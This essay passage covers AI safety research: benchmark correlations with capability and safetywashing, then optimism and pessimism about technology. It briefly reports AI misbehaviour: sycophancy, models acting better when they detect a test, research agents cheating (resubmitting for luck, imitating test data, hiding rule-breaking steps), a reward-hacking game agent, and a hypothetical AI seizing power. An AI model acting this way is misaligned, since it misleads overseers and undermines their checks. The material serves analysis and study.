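Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability score and by score on each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the order is the same, and −100% means it is reversed. For example, if five models rank first to fifth in capability and second, first, third, fifth and fourth in safety, the correlation is 80%.

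For comparison, mathematics scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of 81.5%. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues counted any correlation below 40% as low. In these results, a higher safety score always means a safer model.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
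| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Quality of answers in conversation | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users' votes between two models | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of different groups | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to get round safeguards | −31.4% |
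| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking choices in games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena were common measures of alignment with human preferences, but their scores correlated with general ability about as closely as capability benchmarks correlated with one another. Some of the best base models beat many chat models on MT-Bench, despite lacking the chat models' extra training as assistants.

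The result for weapons is almost inevitable, because a model with more knowledge of biology usually has more knowledge of dangerous biology. It is more surprising that the more capable chat models were also more sycophantic, meaning they were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear.

Sometimes the overlap depends on the formula. Suppose that one model answers 60% of yes-or-no questions correctly and always reports 60% confidence. Another answers 90% correctly but always reports 99% confidence. The first model is perfectly calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches its accuracy, and the second is overconfident. A common measure called the Brier score takes the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, so lower is better:

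first model: 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24

second model: 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.99² ≈ 0.10

The overconfident model scores better because it answers more questions correctly. If we instead compare each model's confidence with its accuracy, the other model has an error of zero and the overconfident one has an error of nine percentage points. Ren and colleagues found that, across chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of 20.1%.

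These figures describe models from 2024 and earlier. The correlations may have changed as companies changed how they train models, so Ren and colleagues recommended checking them regularly. The method also compares different models, rather than the same model before and after safety work, so a high correlation does not show that a particular safety technique raises capability. It means we can't tell whether a new model did better on the benchmark because its developer made progress on safety or just trained a bigger model.

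### Safety that would have come anyway

Safetywashing is presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety. Companies can do it to look responsible, and researchers to win grants for safety work. It can also happen unintentionally, because people tend to assume that whatever a safety team publishes is about safety. Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for reporting scores on a bias test that had a 76.8% correlation with capability. The test's creators had included it only for comparison with the real test of bias.

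Safetywashing exaggerates what safety work has achieved, but the gain in safety may still be real. If a larger model repeats fewer falsehoods, its users are better off whether the improvement came from safety work or capability work. This is progress in the broad sense, as was the electric light bulb, which reduced the risk of fire even though people bought it for the light.

Choosing what to work on is difficult because the safety gains that most obviously count as progress often also improve the product, and developers would probably have pursued them anyway. Safety work beyond the usual course of development may bring its developer little benefit. For instance, removing a model's knowledge of dangerous viruses costs money and may annoy biologists, while most of the benefit goes to people who are not customers. Car companies had a similarly weak reason to reduce exhaust fumes before the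 law required it.

Ren and colleagues therefore advise safety researchers to concentrate on problems that bigger models will still have. This makes sense, but a correlation can't show that a problem will go away without safety work. The more capable models may come from companies that also put more effort into honesty, and the improvement could stop if that effort did. For TruthfulQA, there is some evidence against this explanation, because the correlation was still about 70% among raw models. For other benchmarks, it would help to know how much a model improves when its developer increases only its size.

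More capable models made fewer factual mistakes but knew more that could help someone make weapons, so greater capability does not necessarily make AI safer overall. We can't determine whether total risk went up or down by averaging these correlations, because total risk depends on how much harm each change could do.

### Does a lack of safety limit how useful AI can be?

Developers may have more reason to work on safety than this suggests, because people can't make much use of a system they can't trust. Ren and colleagues mention the argument that self-driving cars were not yet widely used because they could not reliably handle unusual situations, so making them more reliable would make them more useful. They list this among arguments too speculative to settle which research counts as safety work, but it describes well what happens to a product that fails often. For example, a company will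 not let an AI agent handle its email if a stranger can take control of the agent by sending it a message.

Safety can also delay a release. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors it had postponed some models and limited the initial availability of others so that safety measures could keep pace. An unreleased model earns nothing from customers, so better safety methods would have been worth money to the company.

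But this incentive applies to only some kinds of harm. If an assistant gets one hotel booking in a hundred wrong, its customers will complain and may leave. If one request in a hundred million helps somebody make a weapon, almost every customer will still be satisfied.

Rare failures are also much harder to study. Navaie (2026) argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that capability researchers usually have to show what a system can do on average, whereas safety researchers have to show what it will not do even in the worst case. A 99.9% success rate would be excellent for most AI products, but aircraft designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours.

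A developer who wants to be 95% confident that a model fails in fewer than one in a million cases needs about three million tests without a failure, and the tests have to resemble real use. Even then, an attacker can look for an untested case, and a model might behave better when it detects a test. The last part of safety work may therefore be the most expensive and make little difference that customers can see.

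Researchers may also fail to check one another's claims of success. In a pilot study, Navaie examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent check of its main result. Ten papers are too few to give a reliable rate, and only one person classified them, but the result suggests that independent checks are uncommon.

### When better alignment serves misuse

Safety research can also achieve its goal and still lead to harm. Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue in *Position* that alignment methods work equally well for good and bad purposes. The training that teaches a model to refuse to explain bomb-making can also teach it to refuse to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre.

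China's internet regulator reportedly requires companies to prepare between 20,000 and 70,000 questions to check that a model's answers are "safe". They must also prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must refuse, about half of which concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Private owners can impose their opinions too. Elon Musk publicly promised to "fix" answers he disagreed with from his company's model, Grok, and Grok's tone soon changed.

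Safety work is meant to reduce harm, but people disagree about what is harmful. A regulator who thinks political criticism endangers the public could describe all of these refusals as safety work. We can't tell from the method itself whether the regulator is right.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung worry about misuse of future AI systems that are better than people at almost every kind of intellectual work. Such a system might take power for itself if it doesn't share its operators' goals. Better alignment could reduce that risk, but it could also make the operators more likely to use the system to take power themselves. An unreliable system would be a poor tool for establishing a dictatorship because it might abandon the plan halfway through.

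*Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback* also acknowledges that its method makes it "easier to train pernicious systems". Training a model to be harmless helps, but people with access to the model's weights can often undo that training with a little more.

There may be ways to reduce one danger without increasing the other. An AI that took everyone's interests into account, rather than only its owner's, would refuse to help its owner oppress other people. An AI with a limited goal, such as finishing a particular report, would have less reason to gather power than one with an open-ended goal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also favour making models harder to trick and improving how society governs them.

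They do not conclude that developers should leave AI unaligned, and Ball and Hackemann say that alignment research should continue. But their arguments mean that we need to know who will control a system before we can say that better alignment makes it safer for everyone else.

### Paying for safety research

Even when safety research has no effect on capability, it uses computing power that could have gone to capability research or customers. Amodei wants companies to use the time gained from slower development for safety research, but a company also has to decide where to get the extra computing power for it. Gan models this choice for a single company in a paper on allocation.

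The model covers the period between the first AI that can automate the work of programmers and the first that surpasses the best human experts in every field. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months, and the company gives 50% of its computing power to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. Its total computing power doubles every six months.

Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, *S*, which multiplies the hazard rate by e^(−*S*). Half of the usual learning needs no dedicated computing power, because people also learn from watching models in use. The other half grows with the square root of the share of computing power that goes to safety:

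speed of learning = ½ + ½ × √(safety share ÷ 5%)

With the usual safety share of 5%, a year of learning cuts the later hazard rate to about 36% of what it would have been. Raising the share to 14.8% makes learning only about 1.36 times as fast, but a year of it then cuts the hazard rate to about 25%.

In the main example, a regulator caps customers' losses at 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the period. Their share of computing power can then fall from 45% to about 35%, because customers give up the least valuable uses first. Capability research keeps its 50% share, so advances in capability are not delayed.

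| How the company uses its computing power | Chance of catastrophe, higher starting risk | Chance of catastrophe, lower starting risk |
|---|---|---|
| 5% for safety throughout | 75% | 25% |
| 14.8% for safety throughout | 58% | 16% |
| Over a third for safety at first, then less | 51% | 14% |

The last policy reduces the risk more than the second does, and customers lose no more. Its safety share falls to 5% by the time capability is halfway to the end point, which takes about 15 of the 18 months. Knowledge gained early is worth more because it protects people for the rest of the period. Customers also lose less from early cuts because the company then has less computing power and weaker models.

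The starting risks of 75% and 25% are assumptions, not estimates. Gan took the higher one from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Based on the same example, Gan also assumed that safety research is so productive that a year's pause at the start would reduce the risk from 75% to 40%. If the pause reduced it only to 50%, the same early spending would leave a risk of 58% instead of 51%.

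The model also assumes that the danger ends once AI surpasses the best experts, perhaps because that AI can help make its successors safe. In one version where the danger continues, the chance of catastrophe is above 99% even with the extra safety research. The model is therefore more useful for comparing ways to use computing power than for predicting how safe anyone would be.

It is sometimes better for an AI company to take computing power for safety from capability research than from customers. This gives safety researchers more time before each new model, but customers then wait longer for better models and for the computing power that the company could release when the capability research is finished. In Gan's main example, the company should take computing power from customers if most of the released power could serve them straight away. But it should also take some from capability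 research if that research already uses more than about 64% of computing power. Anthropic's accounts suggest that in the first half of 2026, at least 73% of its spending on computing power went to uses other than paying customers, although some of that served free users.

A single company may also be unable to remove much of the danger alone. In a companion model of three competing companies, from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a 54% risk remains even when every company gives 25% of its computing power to safety.

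### If safety research also speeds up capability

Gan also considers safety research that advances capability, counting each unit of computing power used for safety as a fifth of a unit of capability research. Raising the safety share from 5% to 14.8% then makes capability advance about 2% faster. Safety researchers have slightly less time before each new model, which reduces the policy's benefit. But customers get better models sooner, so the policy harms them less. A regulator who knew this could ask for more safety research within the same limit.

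For a regulator who doesn't know what safety research will turn out to be like, Gan looks for a fixed division of computing power that works reasonably well in every case. In the main example, the chance of catastrophe under this division is at most 0.15 percentage points higher than under the best fixed division if safety research doesn't speed up capability, but the difference can reach 5.9 points if it does. In this model, knowing whether safety research helps capability is more important than knowing exactly how productive safety research is.

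Anyone enforcing a rule that AI companies reserve a share of their computing power for safety would have to decide what counts as safety research. A company required to reserve 15% could relabel some of its preference training as safety research and change little else. Anthropic estimated that about 6% of its research computing went to safety, but staff produced the figure by labelling a single week's work as best they could. An auditor would need to check both the labels and whether the work made models more capable.

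### Can AI do the safety research?

Gan's case for spending early is weaker if safety research becomes much more productive as AI improves. In the model, raising safety's share relative to customers' over time could make sense only if that productivity more than triples over the period. AI systems can already do some safety research, and they could bring about such an increase.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents the problem of training a strong model using only supervision from a weaker one. The problem matters because people may one day have to supervise AI more capable than they are. Anthropic reports that after 800 hours of combined work, costing about $18,000, the agents had closed 97% of the gap between the weaker model's performance and that of a strong model trained on the correct answers.

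Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tried a wider range of problems, choosing ten failures that existing benchmarks can measure, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks. For each failure, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. The agents read earlier research, proposed methods and tested them on small open models, and they could see one another's results.

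The agents had to improve the model's scores on three to five benchmarks at once. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect score a method closed. They combined these shares with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together before taking a root, so a method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero. An ordinary average would give it 60%. They also rejected any method that clearly made the model worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

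The best methods reduced all ten failures, and they also worked on a benchmark that the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. This is better evidence that safety can improve separately from capability than a comparison between different models, because each model was compared with its own baseline, so differences in size could not explain the improvement. But the capability check ruled out only methods that made a model less capable, so a method that made it both safer and more capable would have passed.

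Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced researchers for ideas on seven of the failures, and gave each person up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, compared with 20% for the people.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unequal. The people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which must have benefited from luck. But the agents cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for the people, so a company could afford far more attempts with agents. Starting the agents with a human idea did not improve their results.

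Chen and colleagues found that agents cheated in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, and excluded those runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, some made training data that imitated the test, and some hid a step that broke the rules. Automated safety research therefore needs its own safeguards. A false result about deception could do more harm than no result if a company relied on it.

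Agents can try hundreds of methods when they can use a benchmark to see which ones worked. Much safety research has no such benchmark, so somebody has to judge whether an idea is worth pursuing before there are any results. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this kind of judgement by asking models which proposal experienced researchers preferred in each of 92 pairs of safety research proposals. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for human experts.

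Sixty per cent is about 55 of the 92 pairs, and tossing a coin would do at least that well about one time in 25. The test measures agreement with experts, not whether the preferred research would have succeeded, so a model with unusual but good judgement could score badly. Even so, the result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to let AI choose the direction of safety research.

The agents that search for safety methods can also search for ways to make models more capable, and capability research may be easier to automate. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that safety is harder to measure, particularly if a model hides its misbehaviour. Automation could then speed up both kinds of research and still leave safety further behind. They recommend that companies track the two separately, for example by testing agents on both and asking staff on safety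 and other teams how much time AI saves them.

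## Optimism as a forecast and optimism as a commitment

People who accept the same forecast about whether safety research will keep pace with capability research can respond to it in opposite ways. If safety seems likely to fall behind, one person will take that as a reason to work harder on it, and another as a reason to give up. The words "optimist" and "pessimist" don't separate these two people well, because we use each word for both what someone expects and what they do about it.

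### A belief and a decision

Crawford separated the two meanings of optimism in *Descriptive vs. prescriptive optimism* (The Roots of Progress, 2020). Although his essays praise progress, he had been reluctant to call himself an optimist, and had tried labels such as "paranoid optimist" without finding one that fitted.

Descriptive optimism, the expectation that things will turn out well, should depend on the facts, so a sensible person will be more optimistic about some subjects than others. When he wrote the essay, Crawford was mildly optimistic about the fight against the coronavirus and fairly pessimistic about American politics. He regards prescriptive optimism, the decision to work for a good outcome, as a moral attitude. A person can keep it whatever the odds and whether they feel "cheerful or grim".

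Suppose that engineers find a crack in an old dam above a village. The two kinds of optimism combine in four ways:

| Forecast | Decides to work for a good outcome | Makes no such decision |
|---|---|---|
| Expects the village to be safe | Repairs the crack and plans a better dam | Leaves the crack alone, trusting that the dam will hold |
| Expects a flood | Repairs the crack anyway and practises evacuating the village | Leaves the crack alone, thinking that nothing will help |

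Crawford's essay covers three of the four combinations. Descriptive optimism without the commitment can lead to complacency. The two together call for ambitious plans, and the commitment with a pessimistic forecast calls for grit. He later called the fourth combination, a pessimistic forecast without the commitment, defeatist pessimism.

The two villagers who leave the crack alone disagree completely about what will happen but act the same way, so a person's forecast is a poor guide to how they will treat a risk. Leaving the crack alone isn't a mistake, though, if a competent inspector has found that it is only in the surface plaster.

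### Pessimism of the intellect, optimism of the will

Crawford ends his essay with the motto "pessimism of the intellect, optimism of the will". It comes from the French writer Romain Rolland's 1920 review of *The Sacrifice of Abraham*, a novel by Raymond Lefebvre. Rolland admired people who had the intelligence to see through every illusion and the will to carry on regardless. He wrote that such people do not need hope to start something, or success to persevere with it.

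The Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci took up the phrase that April. He was in Turin, where workers were striking to defend the councils they had set up in their factories, and was arguing with anarchists who expected the workers to make a revolution by themselves. Gramsci (1920), in *An Address to Anarchists*, credited the phrase to Rolland and accused the anarchists of "a foolish and vulgar optimism". He was pessimistic because he thought hunger and exhausting work had left most workers scattered and unable to act together. His optimism consisted of building a disciplined party that could organise them.

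Gramsci disliked the wrong kind of pessimism just as much. His *Against Pessimism* (1924), written when Mussolini was in power and the Communists were in retreat, argued that gloom among the party's most able members might be the greatest danger it faced. The fascist government imprisoned him in 1926, and he kept using the motto in his letters and notebooks, where Viewpoint Magazine's *Pessimism of the Will* (2020) traces it. In 1929 he told his brother Carlo that he always thought of the worst possibility first, to summon all his willpower to overcome it. In 1932 he wrote that optimism was usually "a defense of one's laziness", because it meant relying on things other than one's own efforts.

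Gramsci noticed the complacent optimist long before anyone applied the phrase to technology. He also used the motto more narrowly than most people who quote it now. His pessimism was the recognition that the workers lacked organisation, and his optimism was the work of organising them, not a hopeful temperament.

### Presents and treehouses

The economist Paul Romer, who won a Nobel prize for his work on how innovation drives growth, uses a different pair of terms, complacent optimism and conditional optimism. In *Conditional Optimism*, a post he first wrote in 2016, he compares complacent optimism to the way children look forward to their presents. He compares conditional optimism to the way a child plans a treehouse, thinking that with some wood, some nails and a few friends to help, they could build something really good.

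Romer was discussing a puzzle about natural resources. Over two centuries, annual extraction has grown a hundredfold or a thousandfold, but prices show no long-run tendency to rise. In Romer's theory of growth, progress comes from things people do, such as looking for better ways to extract a metal. This effort is easy to overlook because the results have been so large compared with it.

This is why Romer sees "no logical connection between optimism and complacency". If progress depends on what people do, good prospects mean that effort can achieve a lot, which is a reason to do more. They would be a reason to relax only if progress happened regardless of what people did. Effort can also do harm. In Romer's view, fossil fuels are too cheap because nobody pays for the damage they do to the climate, so people who find cheaper ways to extract them are making things worse. He proposes a tax on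 greenhouse gases that starts very low and rises steadily. He wants inventors to anticipate the increases and find so many ways to avoid emissions that eventually nobody pays the tax.

The village below the dam shows what the "if" in conditional optimism adds. Let *a* be the chance that the village stays safe if people repair the dam, *b* the chance if they don't, and *q* the chance that they do repair it. Then

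chance that the village stays safe = *q* × *a* + (1 − *q*) × *b*

Suppose two villagers both put this chance at 60%. One thinks it is 90% with a repair and 30% without, and that a repair is as likely as not. The other thinks it is 60% either way, because the main danger is a landslide that no repair could stop. They agree on the forecast, but only the first has a reason to repair the dam. The decision depends on the difference between *a* and *b*, the number of people in the village and the cost of the work. A pessimist who thinks a repair would raise the chance from 5% to 20% has more reason to help than an optimist who thinks a repair would raise it from 95% to 99%.

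An optimistic forecast can also depend on people not relaxing when they hear it. If the first villager becomes 90% sure that somebody will repair the dam, the chance of safety rises to 84%. But if everyone stays at home because of this forecast, and the chance of a repair drops to 20%, the chance of safety falls to 42%. Experiments can test whether good news has this effect on people.

Romer's conditional optimism is a forecast of what will happen if people act, though it can sound like Crawford's prescriptive optimism because both involve getting to work. The forecast can be wrong, since the treehouse may fall down even if all the children help. A person can also have either kind of optimism without the other. Someone may be sure that a treehouse would be splendid and never help build it, while a pessimist may keep building without expecting it to hold.

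The forecast also depends on a condition that people may not meet. Romer compared the United States to the richest child in the neighbourhood, who wants a treehouse but says there is no point in trying because the others won't help. He was willing to bet that other countries would be fairly easy to persuade once America took the lead. His evidence from resource prices shows that inventors respond to small incentives, but it is little help in judging how often governments agree to create them.

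### Must the good outweigh the bad?

Crawford and Romer use "good outcome" without defining it. The philosopher John Danaher examines the idea more closely in a paper that he summarises in Philosophical Disquisitions' *Techno-Optimism* (2022). He defines techno-optimism as the stance that technology plays a key role in ensuring that the good prevails over the bad. By a stance he means a mixture of beliefs, commitments, desires and intentions, so his definition includes both of Crawford's kinds of optimism. It also covers both people who think technology has already made the world good and those who think it will do so later.

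Danaher's techno-optimist needs to defend four premises. Child mortality provides an example of how they work:

1. The facts premise says what is or probably will be the case, for instance that far fewer children die than two centuries ago.
2. The value premise gives the standards for judging those facts, for instance that children's lives matter a great deal.
3. The evaluation premise says that, judged by those standards, the good probably prevails over the bad.
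4. The technology premise says that technology probably plays a key role in this, so that the credit belongs to things like vaccines and clean water.

Someone can accept the facts and still reject the conclusion. For example, people who think the suffering of farm animals matters nearly as much as human suffering may judge that the bad outweighs the good, because modern farming keeps billions of animals in poor conditions. Others may agree that life is good on the whole but credit laws and schools for it.

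Danaher considers five critiques of techno-optimism. The values critique is that techno-optimists judge the world by the wrong standards. The treadmill critique is that people soon get used to each improvement and end up no more satisfied than before. The sustainability critique is that the gains can't last, and the irrationality critique is that techno-optimists believe in them out of faith or wishful thinking. The insufficiency critique is that technology can't make the good prevail without other things, such as decent institutions.

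He concludes that strong forms of techno-optimism are indefensible but that a modest form, based on human agency, may survive. The modest optimist relies on what people can achieve with technology if they act well, rather than on what technology will bring them whatever they do. This is close to Romer's treehouse example. The modest optimist also accepts the insufficiency critique, so it is not an objection to this view. Most people who call themselves techno-optimists have a much stronger claim in mind.

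Peter Königs, another philosopher, thinks Danaher defines techno-optimism by the wrong standard. He argues that someone who firmly believes technology will make the world much better is surely a techno-optimist, whether or not they also think the world will then contain more good than bad. The definition fits a single technology even less well, because a person can be optimistic about gene editing without supposing that it will make good outweigh bad in the world. Königs adds that we mostly discuss techno-optimism to decide whether to encourage or restrain new technology, and for that we need to know whether it will make things better or worse.

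Because people are usually unsure what a technology will do, Königs defines an optimist as someone who finds the whole range of possible outcomes favourable, given how likely and how good or bad each one is. By "favourable" he means that we should prefer the technology's arrival to the status quo. Suppose someone thinks a technology has an 80% chance of making life better and a 20% chance of wiping out humanity. They expect a good outcome, but Königs still calls them a pessimist, and says that describing those odds as grounds for optimism would seem like a cynical joke.

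This is an improvement on counting only the most likely outcome, and it fits how people treat other risks. For example, people don't consider an airline safe just because most of its flights arrive. But it means that the facts alone can't determine whether somebody should be an optimist. Two people who agree on every probability, like those in Jones's model of AI and growth, could still differ by Königs's definition, with one an optimist and the other a pessimist, if one has much more to gain. Crawford's claim that descriptive optimism depends on external facts is therefore only partly true, because such optimism also depends on how people weigh a small chance of disaster against a large chance of benefit.

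Comparing a technology with the status quo also leaves out the option of waiting. Someone might think that having powerful AI now is better than never having it, and that having it in ten years, with better safeguards, is better still. Under Königs's definition, this person is an optimist, but they would side with many of the pessimists in a debate about whether to delay AI.

### Expecting the technology to work

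Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, used the terms differently in his talk *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* at a conference in Berkeley (Clark, 2025). He defined technology pessimists as people who think artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities, is impossible. Technology optimists think that people can build AGI, that it will be powerful and confusing, and that it may come soon. Clark called himself a true technology optimist and also said he was "deeply afraid".

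Someone can be optimistic about technology and still worry about its risks, because a machine has to work before it can do what people fear. If AGI, once built, would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, then someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of anyone building it soon should see a 1% risk from it, while someone who puts that chance at 90% should see a 9% risk. The second person is the technology optimist and has more to fear, but also has nine times as much to hope for.

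Clark's fear also had more specific sources. In 2016, when he and Amodei both worked at OpenAI, they wrote about an AI agent that had learned to play a boat-racing video game. The agent could score more by circling and hitting the same target than by finishing the race, so it kept circling, crashing into walls and catching fire. Clark thinks that today's language models have the same basic problem, because their developers also train them to score well on an imperfect measure of what people want. He also worried that AI had begun to write parts of the software used to build its successors.

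Clark was optimistic about solving these problems, though he said success wasn't certain. This forecast is separate from the one about whether AGI will work, and it is the one that matters for Königs's definition. He gave no odds, so we can't tell whether Königs would count him as an optimist.

Clark's usage puts people with very different views of AI in the same category. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) compares how several groups and writers describe AI, including MIRI and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. MIRI thinks advanced AI could destroy humanity, while Andreessen sees technology as the source of economic growth and moral progress. But both expect AI to transform the world, so both are technology optimists in Clark's sense. Someone who thinks AI is mostly hype and doesn't worry about it is, in the same sense, a pessimist.

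### Optimism or only resolve?

Prescriptive optimism is supposed to hold whatever the forecast, which raises the question of why Crawford calls it optimism. If a doctor works through the night to save a patient who has a 5% chance of living with treatment and no chance without it, most of us would call her dedicated. We would call her optimistic only if she thought he was likely to survive.

Crawford describes optimism as more than resolve. In the 2020 essay he calls prescriptive optimism an internal choice, but also "a belief about the nature of life, intelligence, and agency". In Lux Capital's interview *Industrial Literacy and the Fate of American Progress*, he describes it as a belief that we can solve the problems technology brings. Freethink's *Jason Crawford*, which introduces chapters of his book, presents belief in the next solution as a recognition that people are problem-solving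 animals rather than as wishful thinking. Unlike a choice, the claim that people can solve a particular problem may well be false, and a long record of solving other problems doesn't prove it.

Gramsci's last use of the motto suggests that optimism of the will does depend on some kind of forecast. Gramsci was ill and still in prison when he wrote to his sister-in-law in 1933, a few months after Hitler became chancellor of Germany. He told her that until recently he had been a pessimist in his intelligence and an optimist in his will, but that he no longer thought that way. He hadn't decided to surrender, he said, but he could not see "any concrete way out" and had no reserves of strength left. He had remained an optimist of the will through years of expecting the worst, and stopped when he could no longer see anything his efforts might achieve.

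In the dam example, a person can commit to the repair while thinking that *a*, the chance of safety with a repair, is low. But if they are doing it to save the village, they must think *a* is higher than *b*, the chance of safety without a repair. Otherwise they might carry on out of loyalty or self-respect, but not for the sake of a good outcome. Prescriptive optimism therefore includes a small forecast that effort can make some difference. This forecast is weaker than Romer's conditional optimism, the view that the outcome will be good if people make the effort.

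The essay in Viewpoint Magazine takes the word "perseverance" from Gramsci's letters and recommends a patient commitment that doesn't depend on forecasts. "Perseverance" or "resolve" is probably a better word than "optimism" for Crawford's third combination, expecting a flood and repairing the dam anyway. If someone says "I'm an optimist about AI" and means only that they intend to work hard, most listeners will think they expect AI to go well.

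### The same commitment, opposite policies

Suppose some villagers want to repair the dam and others want to drain the reservoir. Draining it would remove the danger but leave the local hospital without electricity. Both groups are working for a good outcome, so both can call themselves prescriptive optimists. To choose between the two plans, we would need to know how likely the repair is to hold and how badly the hospital needs the power.

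People who want to speed AI up and people who want to pause it are both working toward a goal. The first group wants cures and wealth, and the second wants time to make AI safe. According to *The Stories We Govern By*, the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), a group critical of the large AI companies, holds that refusing to build something can be a principled response to harm. Refusing also takes effort if other people are determined to build it. Gramsci used the motto to argue for a workers' state and Crawford uses it to argue for industrial progress, so it gives little guidance on which goal to pursue.

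People who share a hopeful forecast can still disagree about policy. Karpf, in *A Reply to Noah Smith Tech Optimism*, argues that someone who expects innovation to improve the world under the right policies should still oppose Andreessen's version of techno-optimism. He sees that version as a political project to protect investors and entrepreneurs from regulation and democratic scrutiny. Karpf and Andreessen disagree about what belongs in Romer's "if". Karpf thinks the good outcome depends on holding companies to account, whereas Andreessen thinks regulation gets in its way.

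A prescriptive optimist's commitment rules out ignoring a crack they know to be dangerous, and declaring the village lost without looking for a remedy. But hardly anyone admits to either response, so most people in an argument about policy will count as prescriptive optimists.

### Can the commitment bias the forecast?

Crawford wants to base his forecasts on the facts and keep his commitment whatever the facts are. This is hard, because someone who has given years to a project has a strong motive not to conclude that it will fail or do harm. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *How to Think about Progress* describes a "horizon bias", the tendency to believe that whatever we can imagine doing with technology is nearly within reach. Someone who spends every day imagining what a technology could do is presumably more prone to this bias than most.

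Pessimists can make the same kind of mistake. In the 1970s the Club of Rome, a group of scientists, officials and business people, warned that the economy was close to collapse because fossil fuels were running out. Romer thinks the real problem was that the ground holds far too much fossil fuel. He suspects the group of motivated reasoning, suggesting that its members wanted people to act and assumed that alarm would make them. But Romer also believes that conditional optimism "brings out the best in us", which gives him a similar motive for finding grounds for it. His evidence on resource prices is still useful because readers can check it without sharing his motive.

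Committed people can be too hopeful as a group even if every one of them is honest. Suppose a line of research has a 30% chance of success, and people's estimates are right on average but spread evenly between 10% and 50%. If only those who put the chance at 40% or more join, the researchers' average estimate will be 45%. Similarly, people who make a career of warning about a technology can be too pessimistic as a group, since those who saw little danger in it will mostly have found other work.

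Forecasts about AI leave a lot of room for such influences. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) argues that disagreements about the future of AI come mainly from different beliefs about history and how technology changes, because people can't learn much about future systems by studying present ones. The public seems to rely on general beliefs too. *Conditional Values* (2026) analysed attitudes to AI in many countries and found that the best predictor of a favourable view was a general belief in the benefits of science and technology. Without the survey answer on that belief, the statistical model was about two percentage points less likely to rank a person who favoured AI above one who didn't.

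This optimism isn't necessarily bias. If most past technologies have done more good than harm, that is some reason to expect the same of the next one. But that record is weaker evidence about AI to the extent that AI differs from earlier technologies, for example by acting on its own. A general faith in science gives people no way to judge how much such differences matter.

Gramsci's habit of imagining the worst first is one defence against a hopeful bias, though it could easily produce a gloomy one. Another defence is to get the forecast from someone who loses if it is wrong in either direction. The fire insurers who paid for the testing of electrical goods were in roughly that position, since they also wanted to insure the growing number of buildings with electricity and so had little to gain from condemning safe toasters.

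## Do optimism and pessimism change what people do about risk?

A biased forecast does the most harm when people act on it. Critics of optimism say that expecting things to go well makes people complacent. Critics of pessimism say that expecting the worst paralyses people, while its defenders say it spurs them to act. Romer thinks it makes people apathetic. Climate researchers have argued about this for years. *Can you picture it* (2025) notes that some warn that frightening messages leave people feeling helpless, while others worry that playing down the threat creates a false sense of security.

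### From forecast to action

News changes what people do only if it changes what they expect, and the new expectation changes how strongly they feel that somebody should act. They must also think that their own action would help, and then follow through. Villagers who hear about a crack in their dam may not believe the inspector, may assume the council will deal with it, may think the dam is past saving, or may promise to help and not turn up.

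Bad news can make people feel a greater need to act but less able to help, so its overall effect is hard to guess and depends on what the news is about. In the earlier example, the village has a 90% chance of staying safe with a repair and a 30% chance without one, so a repair adds 60 percentage points. If the crack turns out to be shallow, the chance without a repair might rise to 70%, and a repair would add only 20 points. If somebody finds a better cement, the chance with a repair might rise to 95%, and a repair would add 65 points. Both are good news, but only the shallow crack gives the villagers a reason to relax. Similarly, a deeper crack makes the repair more worthwhile, and worse cement makes it less so.

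An experiment can show that a hopeful message led people to do less about a risk, but usually not that they did too little, since doing less may have been reasonable.

### Good and bad news about the climate

In 2014 global carbon emissions stopped growing for the first time in 40 years. Hornsey and Fielding (2016), in *A cautionary note about messages of hope*, tested whether such news encourages people. They gave 431 people an optimistic, pessimistic or neutral message about progress in cutting emissions. Readers of the optimistic message felt less at risk and less distressed than readers of the pessimistic one, and were less motivated to help reduce emissions. Hornsey and Fielding had thought good news might make people feel more able to help, but it didn't.

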